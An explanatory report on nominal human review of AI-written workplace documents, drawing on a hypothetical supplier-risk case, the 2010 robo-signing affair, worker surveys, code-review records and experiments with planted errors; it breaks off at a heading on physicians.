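# Nominal human review when AI writes and AI reads workplace documents

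## What does it mean for human review to be nominal?

Human review is nominal when the person recorded as a document's reviewer did not read it closely enough to catch a serious mistake. This old problem matters more now because in many offices AI systems both write documents and summarise them for the people who decide. Much of AI governance relies on human review. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that such rules assume that reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve, however much there is.

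### A supplier-risk report

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer buys pump seals from a single supplier and wants to know how risky that is. An analyst gives an AI system a folder of files about the supplier and asks for a report. The 20-page draft rates the risk "moderate", based mostly on one sentence on page 14. That sentence repeats a claim from the supplier's brochure that a second plant could take over production within six weeks. But the folder also contains an auditor's letter, not reflected in the draft, reporting that the second plant has closed. With that plant closed, the rating should have been "high".

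| Step | Name on record | Text that person saw | What that person could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst skims the report and sends it | Analyst, as author and first reviewer | Opening summary, headings and rating, out of 20 pages | The fault itself: the analyst had both page 14 and the auditor's letter |
| Department head's AI cuts it to one page | Department head, as reviewer | One page, with the line "backup production available within six weeks" | That the line has no source; its falsity only by happening to know of the closure |
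| Committee's AI merges ten such pages into a briefing | Committee, in its minutes | Two sentences on this supplier: "Moderate risk. Backup in place." | Odd patterns across the ten suppliers; nothing about a second plant |
| Director approves | Director, by signature | The same briefing | Whether the recommendation follows from the briefing |

Nobody in this story lied, and perhaps nobody broke a rule. Everyone after the analyst could assume that someone earlier had read the document. Meanwhile, the first cut removed "according to the supplier's brochure" and the second removed "within six weeks", so the claim became an unqualified assurance. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this uncertainty laundering, in which weakly supported output becomes a polished artefact and loses its original uncertainty.

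### Nominal and effective review

A *document chain* is a series of workplace documents in which each draws on or summarises the one before, and AI does much of the writing and reading. A *sign-off* is the recorded act by which a person approves a document or takes responsibility for it. A *nominal review* is one recorded under the name of a person who did not read closely enough to notice a serious fault. An *effective review* is one by a person who could notice a serious fault, has the authority to stop the document, and would use that authority if they did.

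Whether a review is nominal depends on what the reviewer would have caught, not on whether the document was any good. If the second plant had been open, the analyst's skim would have done no harm, but it would still have been nominal. This makes nominal review hard to detect from outside. Kasneci and Kasneci observe that when reviewers approve most AI outputs unchanged, the model may be strong or the review may be ceremonial, and the approvals alone cannot show which.

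Other writers make similar distinctions under other names. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence, uncertainty and reasoning. Kasneci and Kasneci's "fictional human oversight" is a little narrower than nominal review because it covers only reviewers who lack the practical capacity to judge independently. The department head fits that description, at least when working from the one-page version. The analyst had the files and could have read them but didn't, so the description doesn't fit the analyst.

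The definition of effective review follows an analysis by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the claim that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and ask what a person would need in order to do that. Their answer has four parts:

- causal power, meaning that the person's intervention can really change the system or its effects;
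- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would reduce it;
- self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive and to carry a decision through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

Someone reviewing a workplace document has epistemic access if they can notice the fault in it, and causal power if they have the authority to stop the document. Whether they would use that authority depends on both self-control and fitting intentions.

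Some reviews are ineffective without being nominal. Suppose a junior colleague reads all 20 pages and finds the closed plant, but has no power to hold the report back. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns about arrangements of this sort, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so, and the organisation gets an illusion of human control.

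*Answerability* means being able, and being obliged, to explain and defend a decision when asked. A person can be obliged to explain a decision without being able to. When the pump seals stop arriving, the company can oblige the director to explain the decision, but the director will be able to say only that the briefing rated the risk as moderate. Philosophers usually make moral responsibility depend on two similar conditions, that the person's actions caused the outcome and that the person understood the situation well enough. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash, found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one.

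### Not reading, reading a summary, and reading without understanding

People often say "nobody read it" about situations that need different fixes. The analyst did not read page 14, although it was available, and opening it next to the auditor's letter would have been enough.

The department head may have read the one-page version carefully, but that does not help, because the brochure and the letter are not on that page. Working from summaries is not wrong in itself. One participant in *Context Collapse* (2026), a set of interviews about generative AI at work, uses AI overviews for a master's course because there isn't time to do all the reading. Directors have always had assistants who did much the same for them. A summary is a reasonable basis for a decision if someone accountable for the summary has read the full material. In the supplier case, that condition fails at the first step,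 and nobody further along can tell.

A reviewer can also read a document without understanding it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which examined the loss of a NASA space shuttle, described a slide on which engineers had presented their assessment of possible wing damage during the flight. The board thought the slide was so crowded with nested bullet points and clipped phrases that a senior manager could easily read it without realising that it concerned a threat to life. A clearer slide or a conversation with the engineers might have helped such a manager more than extra reading time.

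Even a reader who reads and understands a document can accept its errors because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system produces even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description of people using the machine's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A more diligent analyst might read page 14, remember the auditor's letter, and still leave the sentence unchanged, assuming the AI system must have taken the letter into account.

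### Unread documents before AI

In *If Writing is Thinking*, Steven Sinofsky, who used to run the Windows division at Microsoft, describes how little people read company documents. About once a year he wrote a long strategy memo and sent it to thousands of people, of whom two or three would definitely read it. Knowing this, he also presented a slide version in dozens of team meetings, and still spent months referring people back to the memo. People reliably read only the announcements of reorganisations, and even then many skimmed the text and waited for the chart.

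This is one executive's recollection, and nobody counted readers. But a yearly memo from the head of a large division should be more likely to be read than most documents, and Sinofsky reasonably concludes that people in big organisations probably don't read 40-page product plans and budget papers deeply and regularly.

An unread memo usually does little harm, but people lost their houses over the documents in the American "robo-signing" affair of 2010. In many US states a lender needs a court's approval to foreclose on a home, and supports its case with an affidavit, a sworn statement about the debt. Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. The *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), the transcript of his testimony that June, describes the process, which involved no AI. Outside law firms drafted each affidavit and filled in the figures. Stephan's team printed it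 and stamped his name on it. He compared the balances with the company's computer system, signed, and handed it back. A notary then certified the signature, although Stephan never appeared before the notary, and the affidavit went to a judge who would rely on it.

About 400 requests a day came in. Asked what he read in an affidavit, Stephan replied, "I look for the figures." He did not read every paragraph or inspect the attached exhibits, and he agreed that he did not know whether anything besides the due date and the balances was true. He relied on the lawyers for that. His pay did not depend on volume, and he believed he was following company policy. He said each affidavit took five to ten minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the volume because 400 documents at five minutes each would take 33 hours. Some of the 400 were deeds and other papers that may have gone faster. ABA Journal's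 *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered Robo Signer* gives 1.5 minutes per document, based on 10,000 a month, but even that pace would take 250 hours a month.

Other signers were like Stephan. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* includes testimony from a OneWest employee who spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document and relied on an outside contractor to vet it, and from a Chase employee who claimed no personal knowledge of the contents, only "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". Reading the documents would not have been enough for some signers. The Star-Advertiser's *'Robo-signers' were no experts* reports that some of the bank workers who gave depositions could not define the word "affidavit".

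Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer working unpaid for one homeowner in Maine, finally looked closely and noticed the same signature on several documents. By September, GMAC's parent company Ally had stopped foreclosures and evictions in 23 states, according to Marketplace's *'Robo-signing' comes under scrutiny* (2010). Bank of America announced in October that its own review had found no problems but that it would still resubmit 102,000 affidavits, a figure recorded by the inspector general of the US housing department (HUD OIG).

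A nominal review can be harmless most of the time and still fail in the unusual cases that a reviewer is there to catch. Federal examiners went through about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 mortgage companies, and the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) reports that people who signed affidavits often had not checked the documents. Yet the borrowers in the sampled files were seriously behind on their loans, and the companies generally had the papers to prove their right to foreclose. In a limited number of cases the foreclosure should not have gone ahead, for instance because a law protecting military personnel covered the borrower, or because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was keeping up with a trial repayment plan. A signer who only glanced at the balances would be unlikely to notice any of these problems. The sample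 was too small for the regulators to estimate how many such cases there were, but they took enforcement action against all 14 companies.

### What AI changes

When Sinofsky's memo went out to thousands, he had certainly read it himself. A commenter under the post explains that readers were happy to accept the conclusions because they knew the writer had thought hard about the topic. AI drafting removes that assurance. *How I Use AI Without Outsourcing the Thinking*, a post by a practitioner at the firm Highline Beta, describes the usual result. A 22-page document arrives, and the recipient skims it or has another AI system summarise it. If the recipient asks questions, the sender cannot answer them because they had AI do the work.

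Each side can keep believing that the other is reading. Another participant in *Context Collapse* was "sure the customer reads it", but added that customers hardly ever ask for revisions any more. Plenty of people do work on their drafts. A third participant always moves the AI's text into a word processor to personalise it. That involves some reading, but a person can fix the tone of page 14 without opening the auditor's letter.

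Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, report from an industry panel in New Zealand that a document's creator once put in about 80 percent of the effort and its reviewer 20 percent, and that AI has roughly reversed the split. A plausible 50-page report takes 15 to 30 minutes to generate and hours to correct. They write that reviewers sometimes just have to "let it go".

If a human assistant had cut the supplier report to one page and dropped the words about the brochure, the department head could have asked why, and the assistant would have had a reason to be careful next time. An AI summariser will produce an explanation on request, but it has no duty to give a true one and nothing to lose by giving a bad one. Tate and Yang write that such tools are legally property, not persons, so they cannot incur duties and accountability falls back on people. Having a second AI system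 check the first does not by itself solve this problem. Naito argues that when the accountable person bases an approval on an unverified AI checker, they certify something that nobody has reviewed.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, goes further and calls the arrangement incoherent. It argues that with a narrow tool, the human only has to judge whether an output makes sense in a wider context, but a general-purpose system automates the analysis itself. Real oversight, on this account, takes the time and attention that the system was supposed to free up, so the system saves them only to the extent that oversight relaxes. This seems too strong as a claim about every document, because checking often takes much less time than writing. Comparing page 14 with the auditor's letter would have taken a few minutes, but the analyst had no obvious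 way of knowing to check that page without reading the report.

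## How often do documents pass through people who have not read them closely?

Office workers' own accounts suggest that documents often pass through people who have not read them closely. In two surveys published in 2026, more than a third of workers said that they at least sometimes use or deliver AI output without checking it fully. These surveys count people rather than documents, and they depend on memory and candour. Records of what reviewers did are scarcer, but some exist for software. Since early 2024, the share of software changes that a person reviews has stayed about the same, while the number of reviewer comments per line of code has fallen by more than half.

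### What workers say about their own checking

Resume Now, a company that sells an AI résumé builder, surveyed 1,012 employed American adults in December 2025. Its *AI Oversight Gap Report* states that 35 percent of workers "rarely or only occasionally" review AI output before using it. That figure appears to combine the 18 percent who usually trust the output as it is with the 17 percent who review it only when something seems off. Another 25 percent review it most of the time, and 40 percent review it every time. In April 2026, the trade publication CPA Practice Advisor covered the survey in *AI Slop Survey* (2026), under a headline that left out "or only occasionally": "A Third of Workers Rarely Check AI Output Before Using It".

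People who review a document only when something seems off may well catch a garbled table or an absurd number. They would miss the sentence about the second plant on page 14 of the supplier report, because nothing about it looked wrong.

Resume Now also does not state who answered the question about reviewing AI output, so it is unclear whom the 35 percent describes. The answers add up to 100 percent, yet 59 percent of respondents in the same survey had not used AI tools for work. If everyone answered, more than half were describing something they had never done. If only the 40 percent who had used AI answered, the 35 percent represents about 140 people, or 14 percent of the whole sample. The survey also found that 52 percent said AI plays some role in their working week, which is hard to reconcile with 40 percent having used it.

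A later survey by the same firm, Resume Now, asked a different question and gives a more reassuring impression. In August, *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported that 97 percent of workers rely on human judgment, either their own or that of colleagues and managers, before they turn to AI. The two results could both be true, because a person can trust their own judgment above a machine's and still send off a draft without looking at it closely.

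The larger survey has a more dramatic headline number, but that number is even less informative about reading. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. Glean, which sells AI software to businesses, published it. In the survey, 69 percent of AI users admitted to "botshitting", defined as shipping AI-generated work that the worker has not verified, does not fully understand or could not confidently stand behind. The figure was 82 percent among heavy users, who spend at least half of their working time with AI, and 50 percent among light users.

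The behaviours that count towards the total go well beyond the definition. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* lists them:

- delivering AI-generated work that one could not explain if asked (41 percent);
- using AI tools that the employer has not approved (38 percent);
- using approved tools in ways that break company policy (37 percent);
- blaming AI for one's own mistake (28 percent);
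- knowingly shipping output that one believes is wrong (12 percent).

The 69 percent includes employees who get a draft from an unapproved chatbot and then read every line carefully, and it may leave out employees who never check anything but use only approved tools and could explain the result.

This breadth also makes it harder to compare products. Hinds and colleagues found that 92 percent of Claude users but only 34 percent of Microsoft Copilot users admit to at least one of these behaviours monthly, and they suggest that more capable tools make workers sloppier. But Copilot users may just have less need to break a rule about approved tools because, as Hinds and colleagues point out, companies that already run on Microsoft software tend to add Copilot.

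Two narrower survey answers come closer to describing nominal review. Forty-one percent sometimes deliver work they could not explain, and 39 percent, a figure from the survey's comparisons between industries, sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they do not fully check. Neither answer directly measures close reading, because a person may read a draft carefully and still be unable to explain it, and "sometimes" could mean once a year or every day. The share who deliver work they could not explain rises from 24 percent of light users to 54 percent of heavy users. Heavy users presumably produce more AI-written documents, so the share of such documents that come from people who sometimes deliver work they could not explain is probably higher than 41 percent. The answer does not show how many of their documents those people could not explain.

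The rates are lower in some of the fields where a bad document would do the most damage. In professional services (consulting, law and accounting), 28 percent of workers sometimes deliver work they could not fully explain, and 28 percent sometimes deliver work they have not fully checked. Both figures are 32 percent in healthcare. Construction is slightly above the average for unchecked work, at 42 percent. Workers also estimate that they spend 2.2 hours a week supervising AI output, and 77 percent had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the past month. Many of the people who sometimes deliver unchecked work must therefore also have corrected or redone AI-assisted work.

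### How far to trust a vendor's survey

Both firms gain from publicity, and both have something to sell. Resume Now seems to want mostly a striking number to publish, since its April and August findings support different conclusions. Glean has a more specific interest. *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (Glean, 2026) explains that the company's platform connects AI to a company's own data, and one of the survey's main findings is that workers whose AI lacks access to the information they need are about twice as likely to ship work they cannot explain (54 percent against 26 percent). That finding is close to an advertisement for the product. It is also a correlation between two things that the same people reported about themselves, and a frustrated employee might well give gloomy answers to both questions.

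This worry applies less to the 41 and 39 percent figures, although a vendor that sells a remedy does benefit when the problem looks large. The survey's authors, who include several academics from outside the company, disclose that the sample leans towards technology firms, senior staff and frequent AI users, which probably raises the figures. People are also reluctant to admit to careless work, even anonymously, which would lower them. It would be rash to treat either figure as accurate to within ten points.

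A survey with a better sample and no ties to a product supports some of these findings. The research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults in July 2026, using a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling postal addresses, so people cannot volunteer to join. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), workers reported using 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. They used only 6 percent of outputs unchanged, and heavily reworked or redid 5 percent.

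The 66 percent figure means that, in most cases, the text people passed on was substantially what the AI produced. Any faults in the draft had a good chance of being passed on too, unless they were small enough to fix in a minor edit. Light editing does not prove that people skimmed the draft, since a careful reader changes very little in a good one.

Epoch AI also asked about reading, which surveys of AI use tend to neglect. It found that 39 percent of people whose jobs involve reading work documents use AI for it. For every kind of work except designing software, though, fewer than 7 percent of the people who do it say that AI does most or all of it. This suggests that department heads who work only from an AI summary and never open the full report are still a small minority. Partial help with reading is common, and can range from asking for a definition in the middle of a contract to using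 a summary to choose which three pages to read.

### What colleagues notice

Recipients have a different view of how much checking goes on. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees, asking in an open question what they consider good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. By far the most common theme, in 63.6 percent of the answers, was that the sender should read and verify the material before passing it on. In 18.9 percent, or 187 answers, people said that senders who skip this step save themselves time but leave recipients to verify claims, read through padding or redo the work.

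These percentages imply that roughly 990 people answered the question, and they measure what respondents thought to mention rather than what had happened to them. Someone who gets unread AI text every day but chose to write about confidentiality would not appear among the 187, and someone who has only heard of the problem might. The 18.9 percent figure is therefore not a measure of how many Microsoft staff receive unchecked work. The answers do show that the experience is familiar in a company where AI use is routine, and that most people there regard reading before sending as a basic obligation. Six of the nine researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools to offices, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the complaint.

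Some of the individual answers resemble the supplier case. One employee said a co-worker had used AI to summarise a document the employee had written, then asked the employee whether the summary was correct. Another complained of colleagues who, instead of reviewing code, run "a generic AI review which I could have done myself". In both cases somebody can record that a review took place, although the first co-worker was at least honest enough to check the summary with the document's author.

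Choudhuri and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 38 percent of American desk workers reported receiving *workslop*, which is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to advance the task. That figure includes only the workslop that recipients recognised. Choudhuri and colleagues describe recipients searching a text for stock phrases and other signs that nobody looked at it. Recipients who do this will sometimes blame a sender who read every word but left the AI's style alone. They will also miss the harmful kind of unread report, which is polished and plausible like the one on pump seals.

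Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, analysed 1,250 transcripts of short interviews about using AI at work, conducted by an AI interviewer that Anthropic built. They used a language model to help code each transcript for several kinds of "opacity", meaning that finished work no longer shows what a person put into it. The kind closest to nominal review is *attention opacity*, in which someone appears to have taken part, for instance by attending a meeting or going through a case file, but left the listening or reading to AI.

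Attention opacity came up in 9.4 percent of the interviews, or about 118. The speaker was creating it in 65 percent of those, resisting it in 14.5 percent, and doing some of both in the rest. People created it mainly in case reviews, meeting documentation and research summaries. The largest group of resisters were teachers, who refused to let AI read student essays for them.

The 9.4 percent figure could be too low or too high as a measure of how common inattention is. It could be too low because the interviews dealt with AI use in general and lasted 10 to 15 minutes, so a person who never reads what they approve could easily finish one without mentioning it. It could be too high because the coding also includes people who only described an activity that could hide inattention, such as letting AI handle the meeting notes. The speaker named the concern outright in 14 percent of the 118 cases,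 or about 16 people. Van Nuenen and colleagues had two people code 50 of the transcripts by hand, and each agreed with the model on more than 80 percent of the judgments, but a sample of that size would contain only a handful of cases of attention opacity.

A project lead at a software company told Van Nuenen and colleagues that coworkers are "less involved because they know they can rely on the AI" for notes, and that some do not join the call at all. The notes list some assigned tasks as unassigned and some passing remarks as tasks. The lead reviews them afterwards, so someone still catches the errors. Van Nuenen and colleagues infer that the fewer people attend, the fewer can challenge the AI's account. If the lead also skipped the call, the notes would become the only version of what the meeting decided. Workers in Glean's survey estimated that AI notetakers join nearly a third of their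 meetings.

Speakers in the same interviews were more cautious about work they might later have to defend. Van Nuenen and colleagues call this problem provenance opacity, and it was the only kind that speakers resisted more often than they created. One scientist checks every reference that AI supplies, because people who know the subject will review the application. A technical writer uses a quicker method, asking the AI to quote the first sentence of each source it cites, and says that "so far, that always works". It probably does work against invented sources, but it would not have helped with the supplier's brochure, a real document that did contain the claim about the second plant.

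### What the records of code review show

Software is one of the few kinds of office work in which reviewing leaves a public record. On GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop code, people propose changes to a project, and others can approve them, reject them or comment on particular lines. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, collected these records for 2,135 open-source projects belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They used the records to support a proposal that the people responsible for AI research should have to explain it to independent auditors.

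The study compares January to March 2024, before coding agents were in general use, with October 2025 to June 2026. A change counts as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. Comments count only if a person wrote them beside the code of a reviewed change. The main comparison leaves out 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
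|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that a person reviewed | 77–78% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average length of a reviewed change | 366 lines | 603 lines | 772 lines |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The first two rows come from Bodkin and colleagues, and the other two come from dividing their totals. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 percent of the early-2024 level for changes with no sign of AI, and to 36 percent for changes with AI involvement. Both percentages are relative to the same early-2024 level because the researchers' methods detected no AI-assisted changes in that period.

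The share of changes that were reviewed held steady while comments declined, which is roughly what one would expect if reviewers were more often approving changes without reading them closely. Approving a change takes a click, and a team's rules may require it, so approvals would continue even if reviewers read less. Comments would become less frequent, because commenting on a specific line requires reading it and having a thought about it. Bodkin and colleagues say only that the decline is "suggestive of reduced attention".

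The third and fourth rows of the table give a reason for that restraint. Comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Most of the drop in comments per line came from the average change growing about 65 percent longer, from 366 lines to 603. A reviewer who tends to leave one or two comments on any change, whatever its size, would produce much of this pattern without having become less careful. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which no sensible reviewer would read line by line. Still, reviewers were giving each line less attention unless they also began to spend much more time on each change, and the records do not show whether they did.

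Cleaner code is another possible explanation. If AI tools catch untidy formatting and obvious bugs before a colleague sees the change, the colleague has less to comment on. Automatic reviewers may also have made the comment already, and the study rightly excludes their comments from the human total. The study did not measure how many faults got past the reviewers in each period, so its results cannot be used to separate better code from worse reading.

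A change in the mix of projects can be ruled out with more confidence. The number of projects in the data more than doubled over the period, and the new ones might have had looser review habits, but Bodkin and colleagues repeated the analysis on 332 projects that were active throughout. In those projects, the share of changes that were reviewed rose a little, from about 78 to 82 percent for changes with no sign of AI, while comments per thousand lines still fell to 52 percent of their earlier level.

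The gap between the 79 and 71 percent in the table seems to come from projects that accept a great many AI-assisted changes for the number of people they have, not from a general habit of treating AI code more leniently. Over the whole period, the typical monthly gap was 8.1 percentage points. It disappears when each project is weighted by its number of regular contributors instead of its volume of changes; the two rates in June 2026 were then 78.2 and 78.1 percent. The number of comments per reviewed change is also practically identical for the two groups.

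The two groups are also not fully separate. The researchers could recognise AI involvement only when a tool had left a trace, such as a standard line in the description of a change. They found such traces in about 17 percent of proposed changes by the second quarter of 2026, but many programmers use AI in ways that leave none. Some of the decline in attention to "non-AI" code may therefore be a decline in attention to unlabelled AI code.

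People reviewed around half of the accepted changes from the 42 bulk accounts in early 2024 and only 20 percent in June 2026, although the figure was 44 percent for the projects active throughout. These accounts' share of all accepted changes rose from about 5 to 15 percent. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone and draw no conclusion about whether they use AI. The missing reviews are visible in the record, which makes them easier to find than approvals from people who did not look.

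Even before any decline, only 20 to 26 percent of accepted changes outside the bulk accounts had any comment beside the code, though people had reviewed more than three-quarters of them. Most reviews therefore leave little record beyond an approval, which does not show how closely the reviewer looked. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and a pseudonymous colleague who recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half generations of models earlier.

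Inattentive review is likely to have worse consequences for reports and briefings than for code. Programmers run automatic tests, which catch some faults that readers miss, and a code reviewer can normally see the complete change. The supplier report had no tests, and nobody had the complete text after the first step. We cannot tell from software records whether reviewers of ordinary documents have grown less attentive to a similar degree.

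### From draft to decision

None of these studies follows a single document from an AI draft through its summaries to a decision. This is a large gap, because how often each person skims does not determine how often everyone in the chain skims the same document. Suppose the analyst and the department head each skim one report in three. If they do so independently, one report in nine is skimmed by both. If they skim the same long, tedious reports, the figure is one in three. If each reads carefully what the other skimmed, it could be zero, but each would have to know what the other had skimmed, and in the supplier case nobody did.

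An organisation could find out more from systems it may already have. Software that drafts clinical notes, replies to patients or committee papers could log who opened each draft, how long it stayed open and what they changed before approving it. By comparing the logs from every step, the organisation could at least identify the documents that no accountable person had open for long enough to read. But the logs can show only that page 14 was on somebody's screen. To learn whether that person would have noticed the closed plant, the organisation would have to put a known error in front of reviewers and see what they do.

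## When people review AI drafts, how many errors do they catch?

In two recent experiments, people who reviewed AI drafts missed more than half of the errors. Managers checking job descriptions and budgets found about 41 percent of the errors, and primary care physicians failed to correct about two-thirds of the faulty draft replies to patients. Both experiments were simulations with short texts, and neither shows that AI authorship caused people to miss errors. Managers told that a human employee had written the drafts found no more errors than those told that an AI tool had.

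### How planted errors measure a review

A *planted error* is a mistake that someone puts into a document on purpose to measure whether reviewers find it. The researcher counts how many of the planted errors each reviewer flags, and the share found is the *detection rate*. If the supplier report had been such a test, the sentence about the second plant would have been a planted error that the analyst missed.

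This method measures whether a review is effective more directly than any other, because an effective reviewer must be able to notice a serious fault. When a reviewer approves a draft, a researcher who has a list of its faults can tell whether the reviewer missed something or the draft was clean. The researcher can also give everyone the same document but vary one detail, such as the author's name. If some reviewers then catch more faults than others, the only likely explanations are that detail and chance. Employers can use the same method to check their own reviewers.

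An effective review also requires the authority to stop a document and the willingness to use it, which a detection rate doesn't measure. The rate also usually counts all errors equally, so if a draft has two errors, a reviewer who finds the misspelt heading but misses the error about the closed plant scores 50 percent.

Reviewers could also get a perfect detection rate by flagging every sentence. Researchers therefore record *precision*, the share of flagged passages that really are errors, and often combine the two in a single number called the F1 score:

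F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

Suppose a budget contains ten errors and a reviewer flags six passages, four of them correctly. The detection rate is 40 percent, the precision is 67 percent and the F1 score is 0.50. A reviewer who flags a hundred passages and catches all ten errors gets an F1 score of only 0.18.

### Managers checking job descriptions and budgets

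Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, used this design on ordinary office documents. Wiles works at Boston University, and the other three researchers work at Boston Consulting Group's Henderson Institute. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, most of whom review other people's work several times a week. About a week later, 857 of them returned for the experiment. The researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813.

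Each manager received five documents with planted errors, and had 20 minutes to review as many as possible. That is four minutes per document for anyone who got through all five. The HR managers reviewed job descriptions and the finance managers reviewed budget documents. Everyone in the same field saw the same drafts, but the researchers gave three different accounts of where the drafts came from:

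- the manager had used an AI tool to write them;
- "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reports to the manager and appears on the department's organisation chart, had written them;
- Alex, a human employee in the same position, had written them.

In all three versions the manager kept the formal authority to approve the documents.

Managers who thought they were checking the output of an AI tool found 41 percent of the errors, and about 70 percent of the passages they flagged were real errors. The 41 percent excludes the 12 percent of these managers who never submitted a reviewed document. Counting them as having found nothing lowers the detection rate to 36 percent, which is probably too low because some of them may have lost interest in the study.

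On average, reviewers caught about the same share of errors whether they were told the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. The rates for the AI employee and the human employee were each within half a percentage point of the rate for the AI tool, with a margin of error of about four points. Calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant average effect on any of the main outcomes.

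The result that attracted attention comes from a subgroup, the 23 percent of managers who had said in the first survey that their company lists AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. Among these managers, the "AI employee" label did seem to matter.

| | All managers: "AI tool" | All managers: change with "AI employee" | AI on company chart: "AI tool" | AI on company chart: change with "AI employee" |
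|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 41% | 0 points | 37% | −7 points |
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to self | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

In the subgroup, the F1 score fell by 16 percent and requests for further review rose by 44 percent. For the last two rows, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the company's leadership and the AI system.

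There are reasons to be careful with the subgroup result. If 23 percent of those who finished the experiment had AI on their company's chart, the subgroup contains about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the groupings that the researchers balanced when they assigned the labels, and company charts are not among them. The detailed analysis plan is not public, so readers cannot check whether the researchers chose this subgroup before they saw the data. The difference in detection between the subgroup and everyone else is significant at the usual 5 percent level, but the difference in accountability is significant only at the looser 10 percent level.

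However, managers answered the question about charts before they saw any label, so the label cannot have influenced their answers. It also makes sense that "AI employee" might sound like a figure of speech to managers whose company has no AI on its chart, and like a real colleague to those whose company does. Wiles and colleagues looked for the same pattern among daily AI users, technology firms and large firms, and did not find it. They do not report a similar check for seniority, although managers at companies with AI on the chart were more often middle managers (43 percent against 30 percent). The effect is plausible, but it needs replication with more managers from such companies.

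The rise in requests for further review is less discouraging than it sounds. Nearly everyone asked for another reviewer when there was no penalty for doing so. The researchers then added a prize draw in which managers who asked gained tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more. Many managers in the subgroup had caught fewer than half, so asking was the right choice for them, although Wiles and colleagues interpret the extra requests as a sign that managers were relying on others instead of checking for themselves. These managers found fewer errors with the "AI employee" label than with the "AI tool" label, but they were better at recognising when someone else should look. The share who made the choice that their own score warranted was about 17 points higher.

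### What the press reported

Many accounts of this experiment present the subgroup result as a general one. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarizes a Harvard Business Review article by members of the research team, states that managers identified 18 percent fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. It mentions neither the subgroup nor the lack of an average effect. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, gives the same 18 percent as a finding about people in general. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, gives no percentage for errors but also presents the effect as general.

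The 16 and 18 percent figures may differ because they use different measures. The 16 percent figure is the fall in the F1 score. The 18 percent figure could be a slightly different estimate of the fall in the subgroup's detection rate, which the March draft puts at 37 to about 30 percent, a relative drop of 19 percent.

Krass explains in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, written for an MIT research initiative, that the overall differences were too small to be significant. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers the July 2026 version of the paper, explains this too. The March draft is marked preliminary, but HRD still reports a reduction of about 16 percent, limited to managers whose organisations list AI agents on their charts.

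The managers as a whole did not check human-labelled work more carefully, contrary to another claim in the coverage. The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports that managers missed errors that others caught when told that the work was human. That may be true of the subgroup, whose detection rate was about five points higher with the human label than with the "AI tool" label, but that gap is within the margin of error.

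### Physicians checking replies to patients

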